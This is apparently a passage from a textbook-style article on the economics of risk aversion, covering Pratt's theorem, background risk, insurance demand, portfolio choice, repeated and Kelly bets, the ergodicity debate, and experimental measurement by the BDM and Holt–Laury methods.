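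To see why the first and third statements go together, differentiate u₁ = g(u₂) twice. The result is

A₁ = A₂ − (g″ ÷ g′) × u₂′.

Both g′ and u₂′ are positive, so A₁ is at least A₂ exactly when g″ is zero or negative, that is, when g is concave.

The second statement follows from the third by Jensen's inequality. Let c be person 2's certainty equivalent for some gamble, so that E(u₂) = u₂(c). Then

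E(u₁) = E(g(u₂)) ≤ g(E(u₂)) = g(u₂(c)) = u₁(c).

Person 1 likes the gamble no better than a sure c, so person 1's certainty equivalent is no higher than c, and person 1's premium is no lower than person 2's. To show that the second statement implies the first, suppose that person 1 had less absolute risk aversion than person 2 at some level of wealth. By the Arrow–Pratt approximation, person 1 would then have the lower premium for a small enough coin flip at that wealth, which contradicts the second statement.

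*[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* lists a fourth equivalent condition from Pratt's article, which compares how much people value gains at different levels of wealth. Going from $100,000 to $150,000 is worth 58% as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000 to the logarithmic person, but only 33% as much to the person with a relative risk aversion of 2. By Pratt's condition, the more risk-averse person must have the lower percentage for every such pair of gains. This is why the more risk-averse person needs better odds to accept the flip.

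Pratt's comparison must hold at every level of wealth, so it does not rank a person with logarithmic utility against one with exponential utility and A = 0.00001. The two have the same absolute risk aversion at $100,000, but the logarithmic person has more below that level and less above it. The exponential person would pay $12,000 to avoid the flip at any level of wealth, while the logarithmic person would pay more than that with $100,000 but less with $150,000.

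### Comparing one person at two levels of wealth

Pratt's theorem also applies to one person before and after a change in wealth. A person who gains $100,000 can be treated as a second person with the utility function u(w + 100,000). The premium for every gamble therefore falls as wealth rises if and only if absolute risk aversion falls, a property called decreasing absolute risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, raising wealth from $100,000 to $200,000 halves absolute risk aversion, and the premium for the $50,000 flip drops from $13,400 to $6,400.

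Absolute risk aversion, A, changes with wealth at the rate A × (A − P), where P is prudence. For a risk-averse person, it therefore falls as wealth rises exactly when P is greater than A, as with logarithmic utility, where P is 2/w and A is 1/w at wealth w. A risk-averse person whose premiums fall with wealth must therefore have a utility function with a positive third derivative, and so must dislike downside risk and save more when the future is riskier. But a positive third derivative does not guarantee that premiums fall with wealth. Exponential utility has one, but its prudence equals its absolute risk aversion, so the premium never changes with wealth.

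Pratt argued for decreasing absolute risk aversion on normative grounds. Zeckhauser and Keeler report his argument that many decision makers would feel they *ought* to pay less to insure against a given risk the more assets they have. In *A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population*, Bacon, Conte and Moffatt cite field and laboratory evidence that people do behave this way.

### Comparing two gambles

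Pratt's theorem compares people who face the same gamble. A related problem is to find out when one gamble has a higher premium than another for every risk-averse person. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, considered four possible definitions of what makes a gamble Y riskier than a gamble X with the same expected value:

- Y is X plus noise, where the noise is a further gamble that is fair whatever the outcome of X.
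- Every risk-averse person prefers X to Y.
- Y has more weight in the tails. One can get Y from X by moving probability from the middle to the extremes without changing the mean, which is called a mean-preserving spread.
- Y has a greater variance.

They proved that the first three definitions are equivalent, if the third allows a whole series of spreads, and that the fourth is different.

To add noise to the $50,000 coin flip, suppose that whenever the first coin lands on heads, a second coin adds or takes away $10,000. The person then has $150,000 and faces a fair gamble. Anyone risk-averse would rather avoid that gamble, so their premium for the whole arrangement must be higher. With logarithmic utility, it rises by about $100. If the second coin follows tails instead, the increase is larger, at $880, because the person faces the same $10,000 risk with only $50,000.

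The two versions with a second coin have the same mean and variance, so variance cannot explain why one has a higher premium. A gamble with higher variance can even have a lower premium. Raising the stakes of the earlier large-gain gamble by a tenth gives a 20% chance of winning $44,000 and an 80% chance of losing $11,000, which makes its variance 21% higher than that of the large-loss gamble. But for a person with logarithmic utility, its premium is $2,009, compared with $2,558 for the large-loss gamble. A person with quadratic utility has the opposite ranking, with premiums of about $2,390 for the large-gain gamble and $1,980 for the large-loss gamble. Because these two risk-averse people rank the gambles differently, neither gamble is a mean-preserving spread of the other.

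A mean-preserving spread always raises the variance, but a gamble can have a higher variance than another with the same mean without being a mean-preserving spread of it. Ranking gambles with the same mean by variance is safe if utility is quadratic or if all the gambles are normally distributed. Otherwise it may rank them in an order that some risk-averse people would reject. The Rothschild–Stiglitz ordering avoids this by leaving many pairs of gambles unranked.

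Aumann and Serrano (2006), in *An Economic Index of Riskiness*, proposed a measure that can rank any two gambles that have a positive expected gain but could lose money. A gamble's riskiness is 1 divided by the absolute risk aversion of a person with exponential utility who is indifferent between taking and refusing it. An even chance of losing $1 or winning $3 has a riskiness of $1.64. If the prize is only $1.10, riskiness rises to $11.01, since only someone close to risk-neutral would take the bet. A mean-preserving spread always raises the index. Aumann and Serrano point out that variance fails a more basic test, because it doesn't fall when the same sure gain is added to every outcome.

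Aumann and Serrano's main axiom is that if a more risk-averse person accepts a gamble, a less risk-averse person accepts any less risky gamble. This is weaker than it sounds, because they count one person as more risk-averse than another only if the ranking holds whatever each of them owns. The first person's lowest absolute risk aversion must therefore be at least as high as the second's highest. No two people with power utility meet this condition, because their absolute risk aversion ranges from enormous values near zero wealth to near zero at great wealth. Two such people can therefore choose differently between the same two gambles, and either can prefer the one that is riskier by the index.

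### Background risk

So far, the person's wealth has been certain apart from the gamble in question. In practice, someone deciding whether to insure a car may also have an uncertain income and a house that could lose value. A background risk is one that the person goes on bearing whatever they decide about the gamble. If z is a fair gamble and y is the background risk, the premium for getting rid of z alone satisfies

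E(u(w + z + y)) = E(u(w − π + y)).

Suppose the logarithmic person cannot avoid the $50,000 coin flip and also faces an independent flip for $10,000. They would pay $843 to get rid of the smaller flip, compared with $501 if it were the only risk. The $50,000 flip is a background risk that makes them more averse to the smaller one, even though it is fair and so does not make them poorer on average.

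Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, call a person risk-vulnerable if adding an unfair background risk makes them more averse to any other independent risk. Risk aversion alone does not guarantee this. With exponential utility, an independent background risk multiplies both sides of the equation that defines the premium by the same number, so the premium does not change. Kimball's *Standard Risk Aversion* (1993) gives conditions that are easy to check. If absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence both decrease with wealth, as they do with logarithmic and power utility, having to bear an undesirable risk reduces the amount a person should invest in another, independent risk.

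A background risk might also change which of two people has the higher premium. In *Risk Aversion with Random Initial Wealth*, Kihlstrom, Romer and Williams (1981) proved that if the background risk is independent, the person with more absolute risk aversion at every level of wealth still has the higher premium, as long as at least one of them has absolute risk aversion that does not increase with wealth. They also found an example in which it increases for both and the ranking fails. Absolute risk aversion probably decreases with wealth for most people, so Pratt's ranking should usually hold when the risks are independent.

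The comparison between people is much less reliable when the risks are related. Suppose that two people with $100,000 each must face the $50,000 coin flip, and that heads leads to a second fair flip for another $50,000. They end up with $50,000 after tails, and with $100,000 or $200,000 after heads. Each can cancel the second flip for a fee, which is due whether the first flip lands heads or tails. The person with logarithmic utility would pay up to about $2,170. The person with a relative risk aversion of 2 has twice as much absolute risk aversion at every level of wealth, but would pay only about $1,810.

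This is because the fee buys nothing half the time. If the first flip is tails, there is no second flip to cancel, and the fee has to come out of the last $50,000. A dollar is worth three times as much at $50,000 as at $150,000 to the logarithmic person, and nine times as much to the more risk-averse person. The more risk-averse person dislikes the second flip more than the logarithmic person does, but the two differ even more in how much they dislike paying the fee after tails.

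Ross (1981), in *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large*, argued that the Arrow–Pratt measures are generally too weak for comparing risky situations, and proposed a stronger ordering. It covers gambles that are fair whatever the outcome of the background risk, as the second flip is, even if the two are not independent. As Dionne and Li (2012), in *Comparative Ross Risk Aversion in the Presence of Mean Dependent Risks*, set out the result, person 1 has the higher premium for every such gamble if and only if some number λ satisfies

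u₁″(x) ÷ u₂″(x) ≥ λ ≥ u₁′(y) ÷ u₂′(y)

for all levels of wealth x and y. Pratt's theorem only requires the ratio on the left to be at least as large as the one on the right when x and y are the same. For the two people in the example, the left ratio is 2/x and the right ratio is 1/y. When x is $200,000 and y is $50,000, the left ratio is half the right one, so no λ will do. Ross's condition would hold only if the highest possible wealth were no more than twice the lowest.

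Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2023) show that Pratt's weaker ordering corresponds to a greater propensity to buy full insurance, and Ross's to a greater propensity to buy partial insurance. A person who is more risk-averse in Pratt's sense will always pay at least as much as a less risk-averse person to remove all risk. Partial insurance leaves some risk, like the first coin flip in the example, and paying for it can hurt most when that risk turns out badly.

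Ross's condition is hard to meet. He gave a similar condition for the premium to fall with wealth when there is background risk of this kind. The lowest value of absolute prudence must be at least as high as the highest value of absolute risk aversion. Dionne and Li note that some readers may see Ross's results as negative, because logarithmic utility, power utility and mixtures of exponentials all fail his conditions. The sum of a linear and an exponential function satisfies the condition for a falling premium. Pratt suggested in 1990 that economists might do better to keep the usual utility functions and place stronger restrictions on how the risks are related.

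## Using the premium to choose: insurance, investment, shared and repeated risks

A person should take on a gamble if its expected gain exceeds the risk premium they require, and pay to get rid of a risk if the price exceeds the expected loss by less than that premium. When the person can choose how much of a risk to bear, each extra dollar at stake should add more to the expected gain than to the required premium.

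### Bernoulli's merchant

Bernoulli worked out whether Caius, an imaginary merchant in St. Petersburg, should insure goods he has bought in Amsterdam. The goods will be worth 10,000 rubles if they arrive, but at that time of year five ships in a hundred sink on the way. Insurance costs 800 rubles, which Caius thinks is outrageous. The expected loss is 500 rubles, so the policy costs 300 more than it pays back on average.

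Whether 300 is too much depends on what else Caius owns. Suppose he has logarithmic utility and x rubles besides the goods. With insurance he has x + 9,200 for sure. Without it he has x + 10,000 with a probability of 95% and only x otherwise. He is indifferent when

(x + 10,000)^0.95 × x^0.05 = x + 9,200,

which gives an x of about 5,043 rubles. If he has less than that he should insure, and if he has more he should not. Bernoulli repeated the calculation for a price of 600 rubles, only 100 above the expected loss, and found that Caius should then insure unless his other wealth exceeds 20,478 rubles.

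| Caius's other wealth | Premium for the risk | Insure for 800? | Insure for 600? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 528 | Yes | Yes |
| 5,043 | 300 | Indifferent | Yes |
| 20,478 | 100 | No | Indifferent |
| 50,000 | 44 | No | No |

An insurer who sells the policy for 800 rubles gains 800 if the ship arrives and loses 9,200 if it sinks. With logarithmic utility, selling is worthwhile only for an insurer with at least 14,243 rubles. Bernoulli could take this figure from the merchant's calculation, because an insurer with 14,243 rubles who sells the policy ends up with 15,043 or 5,043, the same as an uninsured merchant with 5,043 rubles besides the cargo.

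Both sides can therefore gain from the same policy. A merchant with 2,000 rubles would pay up to 1,028 for it, and an insurer with 100,000 would accept as little as 525, so any price in between makes both better off. Even if they agree on the chance of shipwreck and have the same utility function, a difference in wealth is enough to make the trade possible. This is because the premium falls as wealth rises under logarithmic utility. No deal is possible below 500 rubles, since the insurer would lose money on average, and Bernoulli thought nobody should sell at such a price, however rich.

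### Buying part of the cover

Caius had to insure the whole cargo or none of it. If he could insure any part at the same rate of 8 rubles per 100 of cover, he should buy some cover whenever his other wealth is below about 15,300 rubles. If his other wealth is 5,043 rubles, full insurance and no insurance are equally good for him, but insuring about 4,200 rubles' worth of the cargo is better than either.

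In *Aspects of Rational Insurance Purchasing* (1968, reprinted 1992), the economist Jan Mossin proved the general result that a risk-averse person who can choose the amount of insurance will never buy full cover if it costs more than the expected loss. *Full Coverage for Minor, Recurrent Losses?* (2002) lists this beside another of Mossin's results, that a risk-averse person is willing to pay more than the expected loss for full insurance. The two results are consistent because full cover can be better than none but worse than partial cover.

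Princeton's *Demand for Insurance* (2009), a set of lecture notes, derives the result from the value of one more dollar of cover. Let p be the probability of the loss and q the price of a dollar of cover. Let W₁ be the person's final wealth if there is no loss and W₂ their final wealth if there is one. The extra dollar of cover costs q either way and pays back 1 after a loss, so it is worth buying as long as

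p(1 − q)u′(W₂) > (1 − p)q u′(W₁).

With full cover, W₁ and W₂ are equal, so the two slopes cancel and the condition reduces to p > q. An insurer that charges more than the expected loss sets q above p, so the last dollar of cover is not worth its price. Intuitively, leaving a small part of a loss uninsured saves money in proportion to the uninsured amount, but under the Arrow–Pratt approximation the risk premium for bearing it grows only with the square of that amount.

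The loading is the percentage by which the price of insurance exceeds the expected payout. Suppose a person with $100,000 and logarithmic utility has a 1% chance of losing $50,000.

| Loading | Best amount of cover |
|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 |
| 10% | $40,900 |
| 20% | $33,200 |
| 50% | $16,400 |
| 98% or more | None |

If the insurer offered only full cover, this person would refuse it at any loading above 38%, because the risk premium for the whole risk is $191, or 38% of the $500 expected loss. Mossin was puzzled that some of his friends bought full cover anyway.

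When losses vary in size, the person must also decide which losses to cover. The Princeton notes show that, for a given loading, the best policy has a deductible. The person bears every loss up to some amount, and the insurer pays everything above it. A dollar of payout is worth most when the person is poorest, which is after the largest losses, so shifting cover from small losses to large ones makes the person better off. The optimal deductible is larger when the loading is higher or the person is less risk-averse.

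### How much of a risky asset to hold

An investor faces a similar choice of amount. Suppose someone with wealth w puts a share a of it into the stock market and the rest into a safe asset. Let m be the return premium on stocks and σ the standard deviation of their return. On average the investor gains amw compared with holding only the safe asset. The standard deviation of final wealth is aσw, and absolute risk aversion is γ/w, so the Arrow–Pratt approximation gives a required premium of ½γa²σ²w. Per dollar of wealth, the advantage of holding stocks is therefore about

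am − ½γa²σ².

Raising a slightly adds m to the expected gain and γaσ² to the required premium for each unit of a. The best share is the one at which these are equal:

a = m ÷ (γσ²).

If the return premium is 5%, the standard deviation is 18% and γ is 3, the share is 0.05 ÷ (3 × 0.0324), or about 51%. For an investor with $100,000, the choices compare as follows.

| Share in stocks | Expected gain | Premium required | Advantage |
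|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1,250 | $304 | $946 |
| 51% | $2,550 | $1,264 | $1,286 |
| 75% | $3,750 | $2,734 | $1,016 |
| 100% | $5,000 | $4,860 | $140 |

Putting everything into stocks passes the test for a single yes-or-no decision, by $140, but holding about half is much better. The best share falls sharply as γ rises, from 154% for a logarithmic investor (γ = 1), who would borrow to buy stocks, to 15% for someone with a γ of 10. Over a holding period as long as a year, the formula is an approximation. If stocks return either 23% or −13% with equal chances and the safe asset returns nothing, the exact best share for a γ of 3 is 54%.

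The formula gives a share above zero whenever the return premium is positive, however large γ is. Pennacchi proves this without the approximation. An investor who holds no stocks has the same final wealth whatever the market does, so an extra dollar adds the same utility in every outcome. Moving the first dollar into stocks therefore raises expected utility by that amount times the positive return premium. Mossin's theorem follows from the same reasoning, because someone who leaves part of a loss uninsured holds a gamble whose expected gain is the loading they save.

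A risk-averse investor of this kind therefore takes at least a little of any favorable risk. Strong risk aversion can explain why an investor holds few stocks, but not why an investor holds none. Explaining that requires dropping one of the proof's assumptions: that buying stocks has no fixed cost, that the investor believes the premium is positive, that the utility curve has no kink, or that the investor's other income is unrelated to the market.

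Pennacchi also shows how the amount invested in stocks changes with wealth. With constant relative risk aversion, the share of wealth in stocks stays the same, so an investor with twice the wealth holds twice as many dollars in stocks. With exponential utility, the dollar amount stays the same. With quadratic utility, a richer investor puts fewer dollars into stocks than a poorer one, which is another reason to distrust quadratic utility.

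### Sharing one risk among many people

People can also reduce the premium for a risk by dividing it. Suppose n people with the same absolute risk aversion A split a fair gamble equally. Each bears 1/n of every gain or loss, so the variance of each share is σ²/n² and each person's premium is about ½Aσ²/n². There are n such premiums, which add up to

½Aσ² ÷ n.

Splitting a risk among n people therefore divides its total premium by about n. The figures below are exact for the $50,000 coin flip, shared among people who each have $100,000 and logarithmic utility.

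| People sharing the flip | Premium per person | Total premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13,400 | $13,400 |
| 2 | $3,175 | $6,351 |
| 10 | $125 | $1,251 |
| 100 | $1.25 | $125 |

In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind used this reasoning to argue that governments should ignore risk when they evaluate public investments. Taxpayers share the gains and losses of a dam or a railway, so with millions of taxpayers the total premium is practically zero and only the expected value matters. The argument requires the total premium to shrink, not just each person's, because millions of small premiums could add up to a large one. Gallagher and Snow, in *Evaluating uncertain public projects*, call the fall in the total premium the more decisive part of the argument.

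*The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes Arrow and Lind's statement that their result comes from spreading risk and not from pooling investments, so their argument doesn't require the government to have many projects whose results average out. If 100 people instead pool their risks, each facing an independent $50,000 flip and agreeing to share the results equally, each person's premium falls from $13,400 to about $125. Their premiums then total about $12,500, compared with a total of $125 when 100 people share a single flip. As the Princeton notes point out, the variance of a pool's total payout grows with every new member, and only the variance per member shrinks.

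Arrow and Lind's conclusion requires the project's returns to be independent of people's other income. Suppose 100 people share the $50,000 flip, but each already stands to win or lose $50,000 on the same toss. Each person would pay about $250 to avoid their $500 share, because the $500 loss would come when they have $50,000 left and the $500 gain when they have $150,000. The total premium is about $25,000, and it would be about the same if a million people shared the flip.

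Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), argue that real projects often fail this condition because returns on infrastructure and basic industries rise and fall with national income. The condition that each person's share becomes negligible also fails in some cases. It fails for public goods, which everyone enjoys in full however many people there are, for an electricity grid that must grow with the population, and for projects that mostly benefit a small group.

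Foldes and Rees also examine taxes, which Arrow and Lind had left in the background. If a government uses a project's revenue to cut the rate of income tax, each person's gain depends on their income, even if the revenue is unrelated to anyone's earnings before tax. Foldes and Rees conclude that the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances. Their objections don't affect the arithmetic of sharing an independent risk, but they make it unsafe to assume that a public project's risk costs nothing. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis discusses the theorem along with certainty equivalents and risk premiums. It says that the information these measures need can be hard or expensive to obtain, and that analysts also use simpler methods, such as changing an assumption to see how much the result changes.

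### Repeating a bet

One person can also divide a risk. Bernoulli described Sempronius, who has goods worth 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats abroad. The goods abroad must come by sea, and one ship in ten is lost, so their expected value is 7,200 ducats. Sempronius should value them at 6,751 ducats if they all travel on one ship, and at 7,033 if he splits them between two. The second ship cuts his risk premium from 449 ducats to 167, and more ships would bring it closer to zero.

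Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), called it a fallacy to think that a bet too risky to take once becomes acceptable if repeated often enough. He had offered some colleagues at lunch a bet on a coin toss, in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets.

The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and the colleague would lose money only if he won fewer than 34 of them, a chance of about 1 in 2,300. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought it would be insane to turn them down. But the largest possible loss grows with the number of bets, reaching $10,000 for a hundred, and someone who maximizes expected utility weighs how bad each outcome is as well as how likely it is.

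Samuelson's proof works backwards from the last bet. Suppose the colleague has made 99 bets and can choose whether to make the hundredth. If he would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth he could have by then, he would rather stop. Committing to 100 bets is therefore worse for him than committing to 99. By the same reasoning, 99 bets are worse than 98, and so on down to one, which he has already said is worse than none.

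The argument assumes that the bets are independent, that the colleague maximizes expected utility, and that he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach along the way, from $10,000 below his present wealth to $20,000 above it. A person with exponential utility who refuses the single bet meets the last condition, because wealth does not affect their choice. They refuse it if A is above about 0.0048 per dollar, roughly 480 times the absolute risk aversion of the person with logarithmic utility and $100,000. For them, the expected gain and the premium for a hundred independent bets are both exactly a hundred times those for one, so if they refuse one bet, they also refuse the hundred.

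Other people can reasonably refuse one bet and accept a hundred. Suppose someone values every dollar below their present wealth two and a half times as much as every dollar above it. They would refuse a single bet because it offers an even chance of losing 250 units of utility or gaining 200. They would accept a hundred bets, which would almost certainly leave them above their present wealth. Once they are $200 ahead, they would also accept the next single bet, since even a loss would leave them above where they started, so Samuelson's condition fails. The colleague's remark about feeling the loss more than the gain suggests preferences like these. Samuelson warned in his last footnote that a long sequence might well be optimal for someone who would accept single bets at a higher income, provided that losses at lower incomes are not infinitely bad.

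Logarithmic utility gives the opposite of the colleague's answer. A person with this utility function accepts the single bet if they have more than $200, but refuses to commit to a hundred if they have less than $10,000, because a long enough run of losses would ruin them.

Samuelson suggested that the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of a hundredth of the size, to win $2 or lose $1 each time. This divides the risk, as Sempronius did with his ships, instead of adding to it. For a person with exponential utility and an A of 0.005, the original bet has a certainty equivalent of −$1.65, and a hundred bets of that size have a certainty equivalent of −$165. A hundred of the small bets have the same total expected gain as the original bet, $50, but their certainty equivalent is $49.44. According to Samuelson, insurance companies become safer in the same way. Doubling the number of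 ships a company insures also doubles its largest possible loss, and the risk to each owner falls only if more owners share it.

He also considered replacing expected utility with the rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off, which would justify the colleague's answer. Under this rule a person should accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would do. The rule can also produce circular preferences. Suppose option X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, and option Z is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. The rule ranks X above doing nothing and doing nothing above Z, but it also ranks Z above X, because Z turns out better about three times in four.

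### Betting for growth

Samuelson's bets were for fixed amounts. When stakes are proportional to wealth, gains and losses compound, and some writers have argued that this alone is a reason to turn down favorable bets. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, uses a coin flip that adds 50% to a person's wealth on heads and subtracts 40% on tails. The expected gain is 5% of wealth per round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so a person who gets equal numbers of each loses about 5% per round. As *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes for a version of this bet, only one path in four is ahead after two rounds. After 100 rounds the chance of being ahead is about 14%, and it approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

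The bet is much better for someone who can choose to stake only part of their wealth. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed that gamblers should choose the stake that makes their wealth grow fastest in the long run. For this bet, that stake is a quarter of their wealth, so heads adds 12.5% to their total wealth and tails takes away 10%. A person who starts with $100,000 would have the following results after 100 rounds.

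| Wealth exposed in each round | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| A quarter | $346,000 | $186,000 |
| All | $13.2 million | $515 |

Kelly's rule gives the same choices as logarithmic utility, since the long-run growth rate is the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. It also gives nearly the same answer as the portfolio rule with a γ of 1. The bet has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 45%, so the portfolio rule would stake 0.05 ÷ 0.45², or about 25% of wealth. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) describes the controversy over Kelly's work as mostly about how widely his rule applies. Critics accepted that it maximizes expected logarithmic utility, but not that every investor should follow it.

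A person with a different γ would choose differently. With power utility, someone whose γ is below about 0.49 would rather expose all their wealth than none, whether the game lasts one round or a hundred, because the small chance of an enormous fortune outweighs the likely loss. Someone with a γ of 3 would expose less than a tenth of theirs. Kelly's gambler will almost certainly end up ahead of both if the game goes on long enough. But Samuelson's objection to the colleague applies here too, since being almost certain to come out ahead does not determine how much the unlikely outcomes matter.

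Peters goes further, claiming that growth explains behavior economists have wrongly attributed to psychology. He calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value. Wealth in the coin-flip game isn't ergodic, because the expected value grows while almost every player is eventually ruined. In his view, expected values matter to a group that pools its winnings but not to a single person, who cannot collect the average over "multiverse clones". The person should instead maximize the growth rate, which gives logarithmic utility for proportional bets and risk neutrality for bets of fixed size. Someone who looks cautious in one setting and brave in another might then have the same aim in both. If this is right, the $13,400 premium for the $50,000 flip could reflect how wealth grows rather than a dislike of risk.

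Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about what happens over time. It applies to a single choice by one person and weighs possible outcomes without assuming that all of them happen. They also give an example in which practically everyone would reject the process with the higher average growth rate. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves a fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in every round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power of 200,000. Process A has the higher average growth rate, but B gives a 99.97% chance of ending up with $10 million. Logarithmic utility also ranks A above B, so the example counts equally against expected utility with that function.

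An experiment in Copenhagen, led by the neuroscientist Oliver Hulme, tried to distinguish between the two theories. Participants made 312 choices between bets for fixed amounts of money and 312 between bets for proportions of their wealth, starting each set with about $150. As Peters reads it, expected utility theory predicts the same utility function in both settings, whereas his own theory predicts more caution with the proportional bets. Participants were more cautious with those bets.

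Doctor and colleagues dispute this interpretation. The experimenters picked 10 of the 312 rounds at random and paid participants only the final total, limited to between zero and about $560, rather than settling each bet as it was made. A proper test of expected utility would have to work out how each choice affected that final payment. Compounding is also harder to judge than addition, and people tend to be more cautious when they cannot tell what the odds are, which could explain the difference even if participants had no concern for growth. Doctor and colleagues add that even a flawless refutation of expected utility would not be a valid criticism of economics, because economists have long known of such violations and many prefer more general theories.

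The blog post *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020) also sides with the economists, although it calls their habit of defining risk aversion by a utility curve for money "silly". It objects that deciding to bet once is different from deciding to bet 50 or 100 times, which limits what the growth argument can explain. Someone who will reinvest everything for a very long time has a natural reason to care about the growth rate. Someone who faces a large coin flip once, or spends part of their wealth along the way, has no obvious reason to maximize it.

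The growth argument also has trouble explaining why people differ in their attitudes to risk. If everyone maximized growth, any two people with $100,000 and the same prospects would require the same $13,400 for the coin flip. Doctor and colleagues point to thousands of studies that have found individual differences in behavior, including one on attitudes to risk among 2,939 people from 30 countries. Peters suggests that people's circumstances may differ more than the people do, but a theory without individual attitudes to risk would have to explain all of this variation by circumstances alone.

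## Measuring a person's risk aversion

Researchers can't observe a person's utility function, so they infer one that would produce the choices the person makes between risks. They use the prices people state for a gamble, choices from a list of gambles, insurance contracts, and data on consumption and share returns. Their estimates of relative risk aversion, γ, range from below 1 to the tens of thousands, partly because people differ and partly because every method has to assume how much wealth people have in mind when they choose.

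### Asking for a certainty equivalent

The most direct method is to ask for the certainty equivalent. Suppose a participant owns a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying $20 or nothing, and would sell it for $8. The expected value is $10, so the money premium is $2. If utility is a power function of the prize alone, then

½ × 20^(1 − γ) = 8^(1 − γ),

which gives a γ of about 0.24.

A seller who expects to haggle has a reason to ask for more than $8. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that removes this reason:

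1. The participant states the lowest price they would accept.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random, say between $0 and $20.
3. If the drawn price is at least as high as the stated one, the participant sells at the drawn price. Otherwise they keep the ticket and play it.

The stated price affects whether the participant sells, but not how much they receive. Suppose the ticket is worth $8 to them. If they ask for $10 and the draw is $9, they miss a sale at more than the ticket is worth to them. If they ask for $6 and the draw is $7, they have to sell for less than it is worth to them. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice* describes the procedure as a long list of questions (the ticket or $1, the ticket or $2, and so on). The participant announces where they would switch from the ticket to the money, and the experimenter pays them according to their answer to one question drawn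 at random.

People have only a weak incentive to state their true value exactly. Someone who asks for $9 instead of $8 loses only if the draw falls between the two, and the average loss over all draws is about 2.5 cents. But this mistake cuts the estimate of γ from 0.24 to 0.13.

People do make such mistakes. In an experiment described in *Becker-DeGroot-Marschak*, participants could sell a virtual object whose value everyone knew. The best price to state was that value, but very few participants stated it. The paper nevertheless concludes that the method is qualitatively accurate. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that stated prices tend to shift with the highest price the experimenter might draw, which should not matter to someone who maximizes expected utility. Confusion could explain the shift, but so could preferences that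 violate expected utility. For people with such preferences, the stated price may not be their certainty equivalent, and *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism and nonexpected utility* (1990) derives testable predictions about how that price should vary with the range of possible draws.

### Choosing down a list

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) asked participants to choose between gambles instead of pricing them. They wanted to avoid the gap between buying and selling prices, which can make the same person seem to like risk when selling a gamble and dislike it when buying one. Their 212 participants, mostly students, chose between two options in each of ten rows. Option A paid $2.00 or $1.60, and option B paid $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last, in steps of 10 percentage points.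 The experimenters then drew one row at random and played the option the participant had chosen in that row.

| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |

A risk-neutral person chooses A in the first four rows and switches to B in row 5. A risk-averse person may switch later, because A is safer.

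Suppose someone chooses A six times and switches in row 7. Compared with A, option B turns $2.00 into $3.85 if the higher prize comes up and $1.60 into $0.10 if it does not. If p is the chance of the higher prize, the person is indifferent when

p × (u(3.85) − u(2.00)) = (1 − p) × (u(1.60) − u(0.10)).

With power utility over the prize, this equation holds at 60% if γ is 0.41 and at 70% if γ is 0.68. The person preferred A at 60%, so their γ is at least 0.41, and they preferred B at 70%, so it is at most 0.68. Square-root utility, where γ is 0.5, fits both choices. It makes B worth 0.548 more utility than A if the higher prize comes up and 0.949 less if it doesn't. At 60%, the average gain from choosing B is 0.329 and the average loss is 0.379, so A is better. At 70%, the gain is 0.384 and the loss is 0.285, so B is better.

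About two-thirds of participants made more than four safe choices even at these low stakes. Holt and Laury then multiplied every prize by 20, 50 or 90, with either real or hypothetical payment. At the highest stakes, A paid $180 or $144 and B paid $346.50 or $9.

| Prizes multiplied by | Average safe choices, real money | Average safe choices, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | (not asked) |
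| 20 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

Participants became much more cautious when the prizes were multiplied and real. If they had a constant γ over prizes, their choices would not have changed. Six of the 18 people who faced the highest stakes chose A in every row except the last, where B paid $346.50 for certain. Participants facing hypothetical prizes did not anticipate this caution, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask about large imaginary sums.

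Exponential utility has the opposite problem. When fitted to the low-stakes choices, it predicts nine safe choices for prizes 20 times larger. Holt and Laury therefore fitted a function between the two, in which relative risk aversion rises with the prize and absolute risk aversion falls. By their estimates, γ is about 0.3 at a prize of $2 and 1.2 at a prize of $180.

Most participants had faced the low stakes before the high ones. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005) pointed out that this order could bias the estimates. Holt and Laury (2005) replied with a new experiment in which each person faced only one level of stakes. Risk aversion still rose significantly with the stakes when payments were real.

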